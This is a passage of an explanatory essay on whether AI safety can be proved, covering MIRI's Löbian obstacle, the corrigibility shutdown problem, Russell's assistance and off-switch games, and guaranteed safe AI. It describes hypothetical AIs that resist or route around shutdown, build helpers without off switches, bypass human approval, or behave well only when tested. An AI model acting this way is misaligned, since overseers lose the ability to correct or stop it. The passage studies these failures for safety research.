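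A reader of the blog Nintil, working from Legg's outline, reconstructed the resulting argument about Friendly AI as follows. A proof that an AI is both powerful and safe would include a proof that it is powerful. Beyond some level of power no such proof exists, so nobody can prove that a very powerful AI is safe.

The same reader replied that the proof could leave out the AI's power. Researchers could try to prove that if an AI is powerful, then it is safe, or prove that it is safe without mentioning its abilities. The Linux verifier, for example, doesn't check whether a program does its job well. Engineers can find that out by trying it.

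Legg's measure of power is also extreme. In his doctoral thesis he traces the difficulty to sequences that a program can compute in principle, but only with enormous computing resources. An AI could be far better than people at medicine and engineering without being able to predict those sequences. In a 2016 post, Nintil's author, who was then doubtful about Friendly AI, reported that Legg's sketch "wasn't solid" in the end.

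Legg's argument still has some force against a proof of *benefit*. A Friendly AI in Yudkowsky's sense is supposed to help people as well as avoid harming them, and a proof that it will cure a disease has to establish something about its abilities.

In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky answered a related argument, without naming Legg, that an AI cannot make itself smarter without taking in information from outside. Some people inferred this from two facts about Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given thing. A closed system cannot increase its own Kolmogorov complexity, and a program of a given complexity can solve the halting problem only for machines up to about that size.

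Yudkowsky pointed out that the limit on the halting problem is an upper bound, and that programs normally come nowhere near it. He said he would "drop dead of shock" if a Turing machine with 500 states could solve the halting problem for all machines with up to 50. Low complexity is also compatible with great ability. A program of 400 bits might simulate a universe in which civilisations arise and do mathematics, and in this technical sense the civilisations would be no more complex than the program. He accepted the argument's theorem that a mind without senses could not go on improving at mathematics for ever. He doubted that humanity's descendants, given unlimited time and space, would ever agree on the busy beaver value for as many as 100 states.

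Even researchers who believe AI is uncontrollable have accepted the spirit of this reply. Roman Yampolskiy, one of the best known, quotes and agrees with Yudkowsky's advice to study a problem in technical detail before declaring it impossible.

### Goertzel's criticism

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was trying to build a general AI, doubted that the proof was necessary or achievable. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), he described the view that anyone who builds an advanced AI "without a provably Friendly architecture" will probably cause a disaster. He complained that he could find no clear argument for this view and had to construct one. Critics later repeated the wording of Goertzel's summary, but the 2008 passages show that he did not invent the position.

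One argument Goertzel had heard, from Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute, was that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would have practically zero chance of being friendly to people. He replied, in an exchange with Muehlhauser quoted in *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default*, that nobody proposes to build a random mind. This is a good reply to Salamon's argument as he reports it, but it does not answer the calculation about a billion rewrites, which applies however carefully people design the first version.

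In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel also listed obstacles to the proof. It would probably need dramatic advances in several branches of mathematics, and someone would have to define friendliness formally. He cited Legg's 2006 posts on how difficult that would be. Muehlhauser later conceded nearly all of this in his essay, and MIRI treated both obstacles as open research problems. Goertzel and MIRI disagreed about what to do in the meantime. Goertzel wanted to build AGI systems and influence them in a friendly direction, an approach Yudkowsky thought was almost certain to fail.

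Goertzel did see the point of proving something narrower. In *"Chinese Parent Theorem"?* (2010), a post on his blog The Multiverse According to Ben, he asked how an AI could keep its initial goals while it revised itself beyond its creators' understanding. He preferred to call such an AI "provably steadfast" rather than "provably Friendly". Steadfastness is very close to what Yudkowsky had described in 2005. In a discussion of Goertzel's criticism on the forum LessWrong, one reader made the same distinction, saying that the AI was meant to prove to itself before each change that its values would survive, and that the designers were not expected to prove the AI harmless.

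### The obstacle in Löb's theorem

MIRI's most serious theoretical problem concerns this narrower kind of proof, and it was raised by MIRI's own Yudkowsky. He described it in an early message to an AI mailing list, *A difficulty with AI reflectivity*, using the Gödel machine as his example. The Gödel machine is a design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that searches for proofs and rewrites itself when it has proved that the rewrite is an improvement. Yudkowsky warned that he had not formalised his argument and that it might contain a catastrophic flaw, and he asked whether anyone knew of existing work on the subject.

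In its simplest form, the problem concerns an AI that reasons with a fixed set of axioms and rules, which we can call T. The AI follows one policy, which is to take an action only if T proves that the action is safe. It is now considering whether to replace itself with a faster successor that uses the same T and follows the same policy. This ought to be the easiest possible case. The AI might reason like this:

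1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. Therefore everything the successor does will be safe.

The AI can establish line 1 by reading the successor's code. It cannot establish line 2, which says that T can be trusted, because it accepts only what T proves and T cannot prove line 2, even though the line looks obvious.

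The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to any system T strong enough to do ordinary arithmetic and to reason about its own proofs. For any statement S, if T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", then T also proves S.

This follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", and let T+ be T with the added assumption that S is false. T+ proves that T does not prove S, since otherwise S would be true. T+ also proves that if T does not prove S, then adding "S is false" to T causes no contradiction. T+ therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. This means that adding "S is false" to T leads to a contradiction, so T proves S.

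If T could prove line 2 for every statement S, it would therefore prove every statement, including the false ones. A consistent T can prove that its proofs of a statement are reliable only if it can already prove the statement. The AI can approve a successor if it can work out in advance that each of the successor's actions is safe. But then it has little reason to build the successor, because a more intelligent successor is supposed to find plans and proofs that the original AI has not thought of.

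Engineers can get around Rice's theorem by designing programs to be verifiable, but this does not remove what MIRI's researchers came to call the Löbian obstacle. That obstacle arises even for a single program, however well designed, when it reasons about a copy of itself.

### Successors that an AI can trust

In his message, Yudkowsky mentions one repair, requiring by fiat that any new proof checker accept only statements the old one would have accepted. He found this interesting but unsatisfying. He wanted an AI that could think about which kind of mathematics to rely on, as people do when they weigh classical logic against its rivals, and a fixed rule would prevent that.

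The Gödel machine avoids some of the difficulty in another way. It compares the new design with its present one, so the doubt about T affects both. A commenter in the discussion *AI reflection problem* noticed that this has an odd consequence, which is that the machine might not build an agent by ordinary means even though it would turn into that agent through its self-improvement module.

In *mathematical reasoning*, Wei Dai (2005), who worked in cryptography, raised a related problem on the mailing list where Yudkowsky was writing that month. Dai pointed out that an AI of this type starts with a handwritten policy and changes it only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. The original policy makes assumptions, if only implicitly, about unproved mathematical questions, and the AI can drop one only if it can prove it false. Cryptographers routinely rely on unproved assumptions,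 but they can change their minds when the informal evidence shifts. Dai did not see how a proof-bound AI could do the same.

The standard treatment of the obstacle is Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). A tiling agent approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, which do the same, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

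One partial remedy is a sequence of increasingly strong systems. Let T1 be T together with the axiom that whatever T proves is true, let T2 be T1 together with the axiom that whatever T1 proves is true, and so on. An AI that uses T2 can approve a successor that uses T1, which can approve one that uses T. Löb's theorem does not forbid this, because the axiom added to each system concerns only a weaker system. But every generation loses some mathematical strength, and the sequence eventually reaches T, where the approvals stop. Designers could start with the billionth system to allow more generations, but the AI would still lose some mathematical strength each time it improved itself.

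A cleverer version leaves the height of the ladder as an unspecified number. In outline, each AI proves that its successor is safe whatever this number is, with the successor counting from one rung lower. All the generations can then use the same rule, with no visible decline. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described their results as only a partial answer. They extended the results to partly unknown but deterministic environments and, in a "very crude" way, to environments that involve chance. They left open how a self-modifying AI that reasons with probabilities should decide what to do.

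Another puzzle from 2013, which Yudkowsky called the procrastination paradox, shows why an AI cannot be given unlimited trust in itself. Imagine an AI whose goal is that somebody presses a button, today or later. On Monday it reasons that its Tuesday self will act only if it has proved that the goal will be met, so the goal will be met and it need not press the button now. On Tuesday it reasons the same way about Wednesday. It never presses the button, because the trust that seemed harmless in line 2 lets it "prove" every day, falsely, that the button will be pressed.

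Using probabilities might avoid the obstacle, since Löb's theorem is about proof and high confidence might be enough for an AI. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI described an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. It sets the probabilities like market prices, so that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits at limited risk. They proved that the algorithm learns to expect no contradiction among its axioms in proofs of up to any given length, and that it comes to trust its future probabilities more than its present ones. Together, these results are a reasonable mathematical model of self-trust. But they hold only in the long run, with no useful bound on how long that takes, and the algorithm is far too slow to use.

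*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, MIRI's technical research agenda by Soares and Fallenstein, includes the successor problem as one topic among several. It calls the problem "Vingean reflection", after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who observed that an author cannot write a character much more intelligent than himself. Separate sections cover error-tolerant designs and the specification of values, which even a complete solution to the successor problem would not have addressed.

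MIRI's staff explained that formal logic gave them toy models of problems that nobody could yet test on a real system. They did not present the logic as a blueprint. Asked whether somebody had to solve the Löb problem to build a Friendly AI, Yudkowsky said it was neither obvious nor certain that working on it brought anyone closer, but that everything has to start somewhere. He also wrote that the kind of logic used in the 2013 paper fits most real environments poorly, apart from the inside of a computer chip, and that he chose it because mathematicians had already developed good tools for it.

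One critic on LessWrong suspected that MIRI had first justified its work by claiming that a self-improving AI must be provably right at the first attempt, and had then found a new justification for the same work. A MIRI supporter asked him where anyone had made the original claim, and he could not produce the exact words. But Muehlhauser had written that the project would definitely fail without proof, so the critic had some basis for his impression.

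### A shutdown button that nobody could get right

If nobody can be sure of specifying the right goals, the obvious precaution is to make sure people can switch the AI off. But an AI with almost any goal has a reason to resist, because it will achieve less of that goal once it is off. *Corrigibility* (2015), by Nate Soares, Benya Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong, examined whether a mathematically defined AI could have no such reason. They wanted it to shut down when people press a button, without trying to prevent or cause the press, and to build the same behaviour into any machines it makes.

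The institute's main candidate gives the AI two scoring rules, one for normal operation and one that rewards shutting down. When someone presses the shutdown button, it also adds a correction, set so that the AI expects exactly the same score whether or not the button is pressed. This removes the AI's reason to interfere with the button.

But the AI then plans as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose it can build a helper machine worth 100 points to its normal goal, or the same machine with a working off switch, worth 99. The off switch matters only if someone presses the button, and in that case the correction makes up for any loss. So the AI scores the options at 100 and 99 and builds the helper without the switch. For the same reason, it would not give up any points to keep its own button working.

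Soares and his co-authors examined several proposals and reported that none met all the requirements, which left even this simplified problem "wide-open". They had an exact mathematical setting, with no need to describe the real world, and still could not find a specification that captured what they wanted. This failure is informative because it does not come from Rice's or Löb's theorem, and nobody proved that a correct design is impossible. If people cannot yet correctly specify that an AI should let them switch it off, a proof that the AI obeys its specification gives less assurance than it seems to.

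### MIRI's present answer

Yudkowsky and Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. The book's website answers "No" to the question *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* It adds that a proof that an artificial superintelligence will be good is probably impossible even in principle. It attributes this to the gap between mathematics and physics, which Muehlhauser had described in 2013. A proof about a computer can fail because real components differ from the idealised ones in the proof. For example, a program can alter a memory cell by rapidly rewriting the cells next to it. The answer does not mention the halting problem.

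The website also says that MIRI is not asking for a very high standard of safety. It supports society taking justified risks, and compares the situation to a car heading for a cliff, where nobody would stop to discuss the quality of the seatbelts. It argues that an AI will go wrong by default if people grow it without understanding it and its drives are only loosely related to what they intended.

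This agrees with the 2013 essay on proofs about the physical world, but MIRI has changed its message on the need for proof. In 2008 Yudkowsky saw provable self-modification as the only route to Friendly AI, and in 2013 Muehlhauser expected certain failure without proofs of correctness. MIRI now bases its public case on the claim that researchers are nowhere near knowing how to build a friendly superintelligence by any method.

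### The scope of the guarantee

The programme that Yudkowsky sketched between 2005 and 2013 gives these answers to the five questions about a guarantee.

| Question | MIRI's early programme |
|---|---|
| Which systems? | One AI that its designers build so that proofs about it are possible, and its successors |
| Which inputs, and for how long? | Every rewrite, however many there are |
| How certain? | As certain as the axioms, the proof checker and the specification, with no new risk at each rewrite |
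| What description of the world? | An exact one of the computer chip, and no guarantee about the rest |
| May the checker decline? | Yes, and the AI then keeps its present code |

The first answer is restrictive enough that the theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues does not apply to the programme. In an October 2013 conversation published by MIRI (2014), Yudkowsky insisted that safety had to be built into an AI from the ground up, and that researchers could not hand it over to whichever project was building one. Muehlhauser suggested that perhaps only the top layer of control in an early AI would be simple enough for a formal proof, which narrows the guarantee further. Neither proposed to determine whether an arbitrary finished system was safe.

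The last answer lets the AI reject some good rewrites, as any sound checker must. This limitation is much more serious for the AI than for the Linux verifier, because Löb's theorem makes the AI refuse even successors that reason exactly as it does. The published remedies reduce the problem in simplified models, but no one has applied them to a working AI. MIRI never built a system that the proofs could apply to, and today's leading systems are neural networks, whose contents come from training and are nothing like the transparent code that Yudkowsky had in mind.

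## What is proved in "provably beneficial" AI?

MIRI looked for a scoring rule that would leave an AI no reason to resist its shutdown button, and found none that worked. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested another way to get the same behaviour. Suppose an AI's goal is to give people what they want, and it knows it may be mistaken about what that is. If a person reaches for the button, that is evidence that the AI is doing something wrong, so the AI should let them press it.

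Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) turns this idea into three principles. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour, including what people say and choose. Russell's essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* calls this uncertainty crucial to building AI systems "of arbitrary intelligence that are provably beneficial to humans". Alfonseca and colleagues seem to deny that anyone could prove such a thing, so it matters what the proof would be about.

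In conference slides, Russell (2017) outlined a plan for proving that AI is beneficial. Researchers define a formal problem, F, assume that the machine solves it arbitrarily well, and try to prove that a person is better off with a machine that solves F. They then gradually make F more realistic. No step in this plan involves checking whether a finished program is safe.

### Assistance games

Russell's candidate for F is the assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined under the name in their title. Inverse reinforcement learning means working out what someone is trying to achieve by watching what they do. The game has two players, a human and a machine, and its definition lists:

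- the possible states of the world, and the actions open to each player;
- the probability of each next state, given the present state and both players' actions;
- a parameter θ that stands for the human's preferences, and a reward function that gives the value of every state and pair of actions for each θ;
- the starting probabilities of the states and of the values of θ, which both players know;
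- a discount factor, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an earlier one.

Only the human knows θ. At each step both players act, see what the other did, and receive the same reward, which depends on θ. An optimal solution is a pair of strategies, one for each player, that earns the highest expected total reward.

In an example of the game from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a machine makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, and at the start every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Suppose θ is 0.52. If she thinks only of her own output, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The machine infers that θ is above 0.5, takes the average of 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each, her own items are worth 1, but the machine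 infers that she values the two kinds equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.04 on her own items and gains 3.2 from the machine's. In an optimal solution, people therefore teach and the machine learns, although nobody programmed either to do so.

The optimal pair of strategies is the best the person and the machine could achieve if they coordinated perfectly before the game began. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that finding this pair is not the same as solving the game in practice, because a real person has not agreed on a strategy with the machine.

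### The off-switch theorem

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies this framework to a single decision. The machine is considering an action whose value to the human is U. It can act at once, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also announce the action and wait for the human, who either allows it, yielding U, or switches the machine off, yielding 0. The human knows U, but the machine has only probabilities for its possible values.

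If the human allows the action exactly when U is at least 0, waiting is never worse for the machine than acting or switching itself off. If the machine also assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative, waiting is strictly better than either.

Suppose the machine gives the action a 60% chance of being worth +10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. Switching off is worth 0. If the machine waits, the human allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The machine does best by waiting and leaving the switch alone, even if it is 99% sure that the action is good.

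People make mistakes, however. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, she blocks some good actions and allows some bad ones, and waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*.

This beats acting, at 2, only while *e* is below 0.4. The same calculation for more confident machines gives:

| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting if the human never errs | Error rate at which waiting stops being better |
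|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

When a good action gains as much as a bad one loses, the machine waits only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the machine is. In the last row, the machine is certain that its action is good, so it has no incentive to wait. Waiting is as good as acting if the human never errs, and worse if there is any chance of error.

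Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worked out the general trade-off for a machine whose estimate of U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Its incentive to wait is

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C).

π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, and the slope π′ measures how strongly her choice depends on that value. C is the event that she overrules the machine's best guess. The second term is what the machine would expect to lose if overruling were a random event, such as a lightning strike. The incentive rises with the machine's uncertainty and the human's good judgement. In the paper's example, it should vanish when a driverless car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, because the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

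Designers can't make the machine as uncertain as possible, because it would then know too little to propose anything useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that exaggerating the machine's uncertainty strengthens its incentive to wait but lowers the value it produces, and that the loss is larger when it has more actions to choose from.

The model contains two separate protections. If the machine's probabilities are right, it does at least as well on average as a machine that is off, whatever the human does, because it can always switch itself off. If the human always judges correctly, she stops every harmful action the machine submits to her, even if its probabilities are badly wrong, as long as they leave it some doubt. The machine is dangerous when it is confidently mistaken and expects people to err.

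### A mistake in the machine's model

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed how a small programming error can produce such a machine. In his example, an action is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so it either gains 2 or loses 50. The machine has to learn θ from the human, but in one case in ten a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus. The faulty machine calculates that the action is worth either 2 or 54. When the human tells it to shut down, it learns something about θ, but the action looks good whatever θ is, so it carries on.

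The machine is uncertain, as Russell's principles require, but it gives the truth no probability. The fault and the bad value of θ coincide in 5% of cases. A loss of 50 in those cases averages to a loss of 2.5 over all cases, which is more than the human can gain from the rest. Carey adds that wrong starting probabilities can have the same effect as the wrong sign.

Directly programming the machine to obey a shutdown instruction restores a positive result in the simplest version of the game. But if the machine can avoid the place where it would receive the instruction, the faulty version will. Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should be small and simple enough for engineers to verify rigorously, and work even if the rest of the system is full of errors. This proposal is much closer to formal verification than to the off-switch theorem, which holds only if the machine's entire model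 of human preferences allows for the true ones.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged a further limit. In their game, the human's decision is the machine's only source of information about U. A machine with other sources might disable the switch, consult those sources, and then decide for itself.

### Signals that the machine can't rely on

In *Human Compatible*, Russell explains the theorem with a personal assistant, Rob, who is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) makes Rob more confident than he is in the book: he thinks the hotel's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice always answers truthfully, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so Rob asks. But suppose her answer is misleading with probability ε, because Rob mishears her or because she is lying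 or deceiving herself about what she wants. Then asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, and Rob does better to book without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%.

Neth accepts that Rob is right to do so if his probabilities are reasonable, since an assistant that is probably correct shouldn't give way to an answer that is probably a slip. But the off-switch model was meant to protect people when designers cannot write down human preferences correctly, and correct starting probabilities over those preferences are presumably just as hard to write down. Neth then gives another, higher-stakes example from Russell's book, a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. If Rob is confident enough in the plan, then by the same arithmetic he carries it out without asking.

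Neth also doubts that machines will always want to learn what people prefer. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never makes a decision worse on average, which is the principle behind the off-switch theorem. His proof assumes a decision-maker that maximises expected value and is certain to revise its probabilities by the standard rule. Exact revision is computationally intractable in general, so a realistic machine should allow for getting the revision wrong, and in some situations it should then refuse free information. Neth does not estimate how common those situations are, and they might be rare, but they mean the theorem cannot guarantee that a realistic machine will always want to learn.

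### What the human doesn't know

The human in the original game knows everything relevant to the decision. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, with Russell among the authors, removed that assumption. In their main example, a person wants to delete some files with a program that the machine has obtained. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The program suits one version or the other, and only the machine knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the program is worth:

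| | Program for 1.0 | Program for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| She has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| She has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the machine always asks the human. With version 1.0, the average payoff of agreeing is −1, so she refuses. With version 2.0, it is +2, so she agrees. The overall average is 1. If the machine instead runs programs for version 1.0 without asking, and asks only about the others, the average rises to 1.75, and no other pair of strategies does as well. The best machine therefore sometimes bypasses the human, even though she makes no mistakes in this example and the machine's probabilities are exactly right.

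Garber and colleagues prove that the machine can always defer without loss if it knows nothing relevant that the human doesn't know, and that it never needs to defer if the human knows nothing relevant that it doesn't. The second case is the worrying one for an AI much better informed than people. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make it best for the machine to defer less often, and so can letting the two exchange limited information. *Human Control* (2023), a paper on definitions of shutdown, proves that a machine of Russell's type is "shutdown aligned" under four strong assumptions, including that the human never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the machine knows what the human has observed.

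In slides for a talk, Russell (2019) lists two theorems about the off-switch model together. One states that the machine has a positive incentive to let people switch it off, and the other that it is provably beneficial. In the file example, the person is better off by her own standards with a machine that sometimes ignores the switch, so proving that a machine is beneficial does not prove that people can control it.

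### Behaviour does not determine preferences

All these results assume that the machine can learn what people want by watching them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that it can't do so from behaviour alone. They model a person as a reward function, which describes what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all her biases and mistakes. The machine sees only her actions.

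Their first theorem states that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour. A woman who loses at chess, for example, may want to win and play badly, want to lose and play well, or have no preference and move the pieces out of habit. A machine can't find out which by watching more games, since the theorem holds even if it knows what she would do in every possible situation. Nor can it find a safe compromise if it has to allow for all these explanations. Whatever strategy it follows, some possible preferences make it fall short by at least half of the largest shortfall that any strategy could have.

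Scientists often choose the simplest explanation in cases like this. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity and find that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help. Anyone with a sensible account of what the woman wants and how she pursues it can reverse both parts, so that she wants the opposite and acts against her own wants. The reversed account is hardly longer than the original. The account in which she has no preferences is among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without proving it, that a sensible account is more complex than these because it must detail the strength of each of her biases.

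Adding assumptions about how people's wants relate to their actions can solve this problem. People make such assumptions whenever they judge what somebody else is trying to do, and they often agree, so useful ones must exist. An assistance game assumes that the human knows her own preferences and acts to promote them, at least approximately. Engineers usually get around Rice's theorem in a similar way, by choosing to write programs whose properties they can prove, but nobody can choose how human minds turn preferences into behaviour. If the assumption about people is false, the machine may become certain of the wrong preferences.

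Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, again including Russell, point out in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020) that when a machine serves more than one person, impossibility theorems about voting apply, and people may misrepresent what they want in order to pull the machine in their direction. They study whether people are discouraged from doing this because they would have to act against their own preferences.

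### Russell's own account of the limits

*Human Compatible* describes the theorem Russell would eventually like to have. Roughly, it would state that a machine built from certain components in a certain way will, with very high probability, behave in a way very close in value to the best that any machine with the same computing power and physical abilities could achieve. Russell explains that the theorem can't promise the best possible behaviour because computing that is almost certainly impossible. He says "very high probability" and "very close" because a machine that learns can rarely do better. He also warns that such theorems usually treat the program as separate from the world it acts on, although a real program sits in physical memory that its own actions might change. He says researchers are a long way from proving anything like this about really intelligent machines in the real world.

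Russell (2024) was still cautious five years later in his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*. He hoped that people would be happy with the result if machines solved the assistance game, and added "I think under certain assumptions we can prove" it. As complications, he listed real people's irrationality, the presence of many people and many machines, and the risk that a machine will change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. He said the idea that several machines playing the game would cooperate was a "folk theorem" that had not yet been formulated or proved.

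Solving the games is also hard. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a machine need only keep track of the present state and its probabilities for θ, which makes the problem exponentially easier than general games of this kind. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) reports that planning is still too slow to do while the machine is running, and gives an exact solution for games in which a single step can remove the machine's uncertainty. *AssistanceZero* (2025) is the most ambitious practical attempt. It uses a building game similar to Minecraft with about 10^400 possible preferences, while earlier experiments mostly had about ten or fewer. Its results come from training and testing, and do not prove that the assistant always plays well.

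*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) proves a guarantee for a simplified, repeated version of the assistance game. It gives a pair of efficient algorithms, one for the human and one for the AI, and compares their total reward with 63% (precisely, 1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. Over T rounds, the shortfall grows no faster than about T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. But the guarantee assumes that the human follows her algorithm too.

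### How this fits with the uncontrollability proofs

Russell's theorems concern the best strategies in a game, so they do not conflict with Rice's theorem. Rice's theorem would rule out a procedure that decides, for any finished AI, whether it plays an assistance game well, but Russell doesn't want one. In the 2024 talk he compared making existing AI systems safe to making whatever arrives in an alien spaceship safe, and called the task hopeless. He wants engineers to build systems safe by construction, which is also CSER's answer to Alfonseca and colleagues.

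The impossibility proof does bear on one assumption of the off-switch theorem, that the human allows an action exactly when its value is at least 0. If she also always reaches a decision, she is a perfect harm-checker. When the proposed action is to run HaltHarm on an arbitrary program T, no algorithm can always judge it correctly, and there is little reason to think that people can. She could refuse whatever she isn't sure about, as a sound checker does. But from the machine's side, refusing good actions is also an error. In the example above, a machine that is 90% sure of its action gains by bypassing her if she refuses more than one good action in nine. Software that fails the Linux verifier's check can't bypass it, because the kernel doesn't run it.

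Neth cites a proof from computability theory that no algorithm can revise probabilities exactly in every case when quantities can vary continuously. Some of the ideal players in these theorems therefore can't be programs, and a proof about a real machine would have to cover the approximations it uses.

The larger gap is between the game and the systems that companies train. The theorems apply to a machine that maximises the expected value of human preferences, and Neth notes that nothing in the transformer, the design behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to such a rule. Russell thinks training a model to imitate people is likely to give it human goals of its own, which is different from wanting to help people reach theirs. Nobody has proved that any of these systems plays an assistance game, and the theorems don't provide a way to find out.

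| Question | Russell's "provably beneficial" AI |
|---|---|
| Which systems? | Ideal players of an assistance game, and any real machine that someone can show to be close to one |
| Which inputs, and for how long? | One decision in the off-switch theorem; every step of the game in the general theory |
| How certain? | Mathematically certain about averages, so an individual decision may still turn out badly |
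| What description of the world? | Correct starting probabilities, and people who know their preferences and act on them well enough |
| May the checker decline? | There is no checker; the human may refuse an action, if the machine asks her |

Russell also supports a kind of proof that does have a checker. In the 2024 talk he said that "safe" is too general a property to prove, and proposed that developers prove narrower claims, such as that an AI will not copy itself without permission or break into other computers. He wanted computer hardware to refuse any software without such a proof, and named Necula's proof-carrying code as the method. He also co-authored the founding paper of guaranteed safe AI, which relies on a verifier too.

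## What would guaranteed safe AI guarantee?

Russell was one of the 17 authors who named guaranteed safe AI in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024). The paper begins with the weakness of testing. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. An AI might also behave well only when it detects a test. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of powerful AI to supply the kind of quantitative evidence that regulators demand for aircraft and nuclear power plants.

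"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one whose world model, specification and verifier together produce a quantitative safety guarantee. The world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. It should cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and where it can't be exact, it should include too many possibilities rather than too few. The specification states which effects are acceptable, and ideally the public would help decide how much risk it allows. The verifier provides a proof, a bound on the probability of harm, or a comparable assurance that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

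Without a world model, a verifier can check only how an AI's outputs relate to its inputs. That may be enough for "never print a password", but not for "never injure a pedestrian", which depends on what happens after the output leaves the computer.

### A self-driving car with a backup

Some tasks need only a small world model. In one of the paper's examples, a language model translates a program from C to Rust. The specification requires that the two programs do the same thing and that the new one lacks certain security flaws. The world model lists the inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do.

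A self-driving car needs a far more complex specification and world model. The specification is a "rulebook" that ranks rules by priority, so avoiding a collision might outrank staying in the lane. The world model covers the rest of the car, the road, the weather, other road users, and what people want. Experts write some of the model, and the rest comes from data. The car uses neural networks to recognise objects, and nobody can define exactly what counts as correctly recognising a pedestrian. But engineers can state that the car must not hit anyone and try to verify the whole car against that rule.

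The car also monitors whether the assumptions in its world model still hold. Suppose the model assumes that braking slows the car by at least 5 metres per second every second, so that it can stop from 10 metres per second within 10 metres. On a wet road, the brakes might slow it by only 2 metres per second every second, and it would need 25 metres. When the monitor predicts such conditions, it hands control to a backup system, which only has to keep a smaller set of core safety rules and assumes less about the road. The handover has to come early, because the car can't stop in time if it detects the water only 15 metres from an obstacle. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that simply switching off the controller of a moving car would not be safe.

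### Three scales

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the approaches to each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. Here is their scale for world models, illustrated with the example of a car.

| Level | World model | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so the assumptions are hidden in the training data | A network trained to copy human drivers |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can read | A network that predicts the next few seconds of video |
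| 2 | A learned generator of cause-and-effect models, tested on whether it takes human-made models seriously | Learned traffic models that give due weight to the textbook laws of braking |
| 3 | Cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited | A traffic model that engineers have read line by line |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics | A braking model derived from mechanics |
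| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | "Never accelerate and brake at once" |

Level 0 has no world model because the developers haven't stated their assumptions, and level 5 has none because it needs no assumptions. Very few useful requirements hold in every possible world, as level 5 requires. At level 4, a sound simplification is one whose predictions always include what would really happen, as in abstract interpretation. One system can mix levels, for example by using a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser one of the people nearby.

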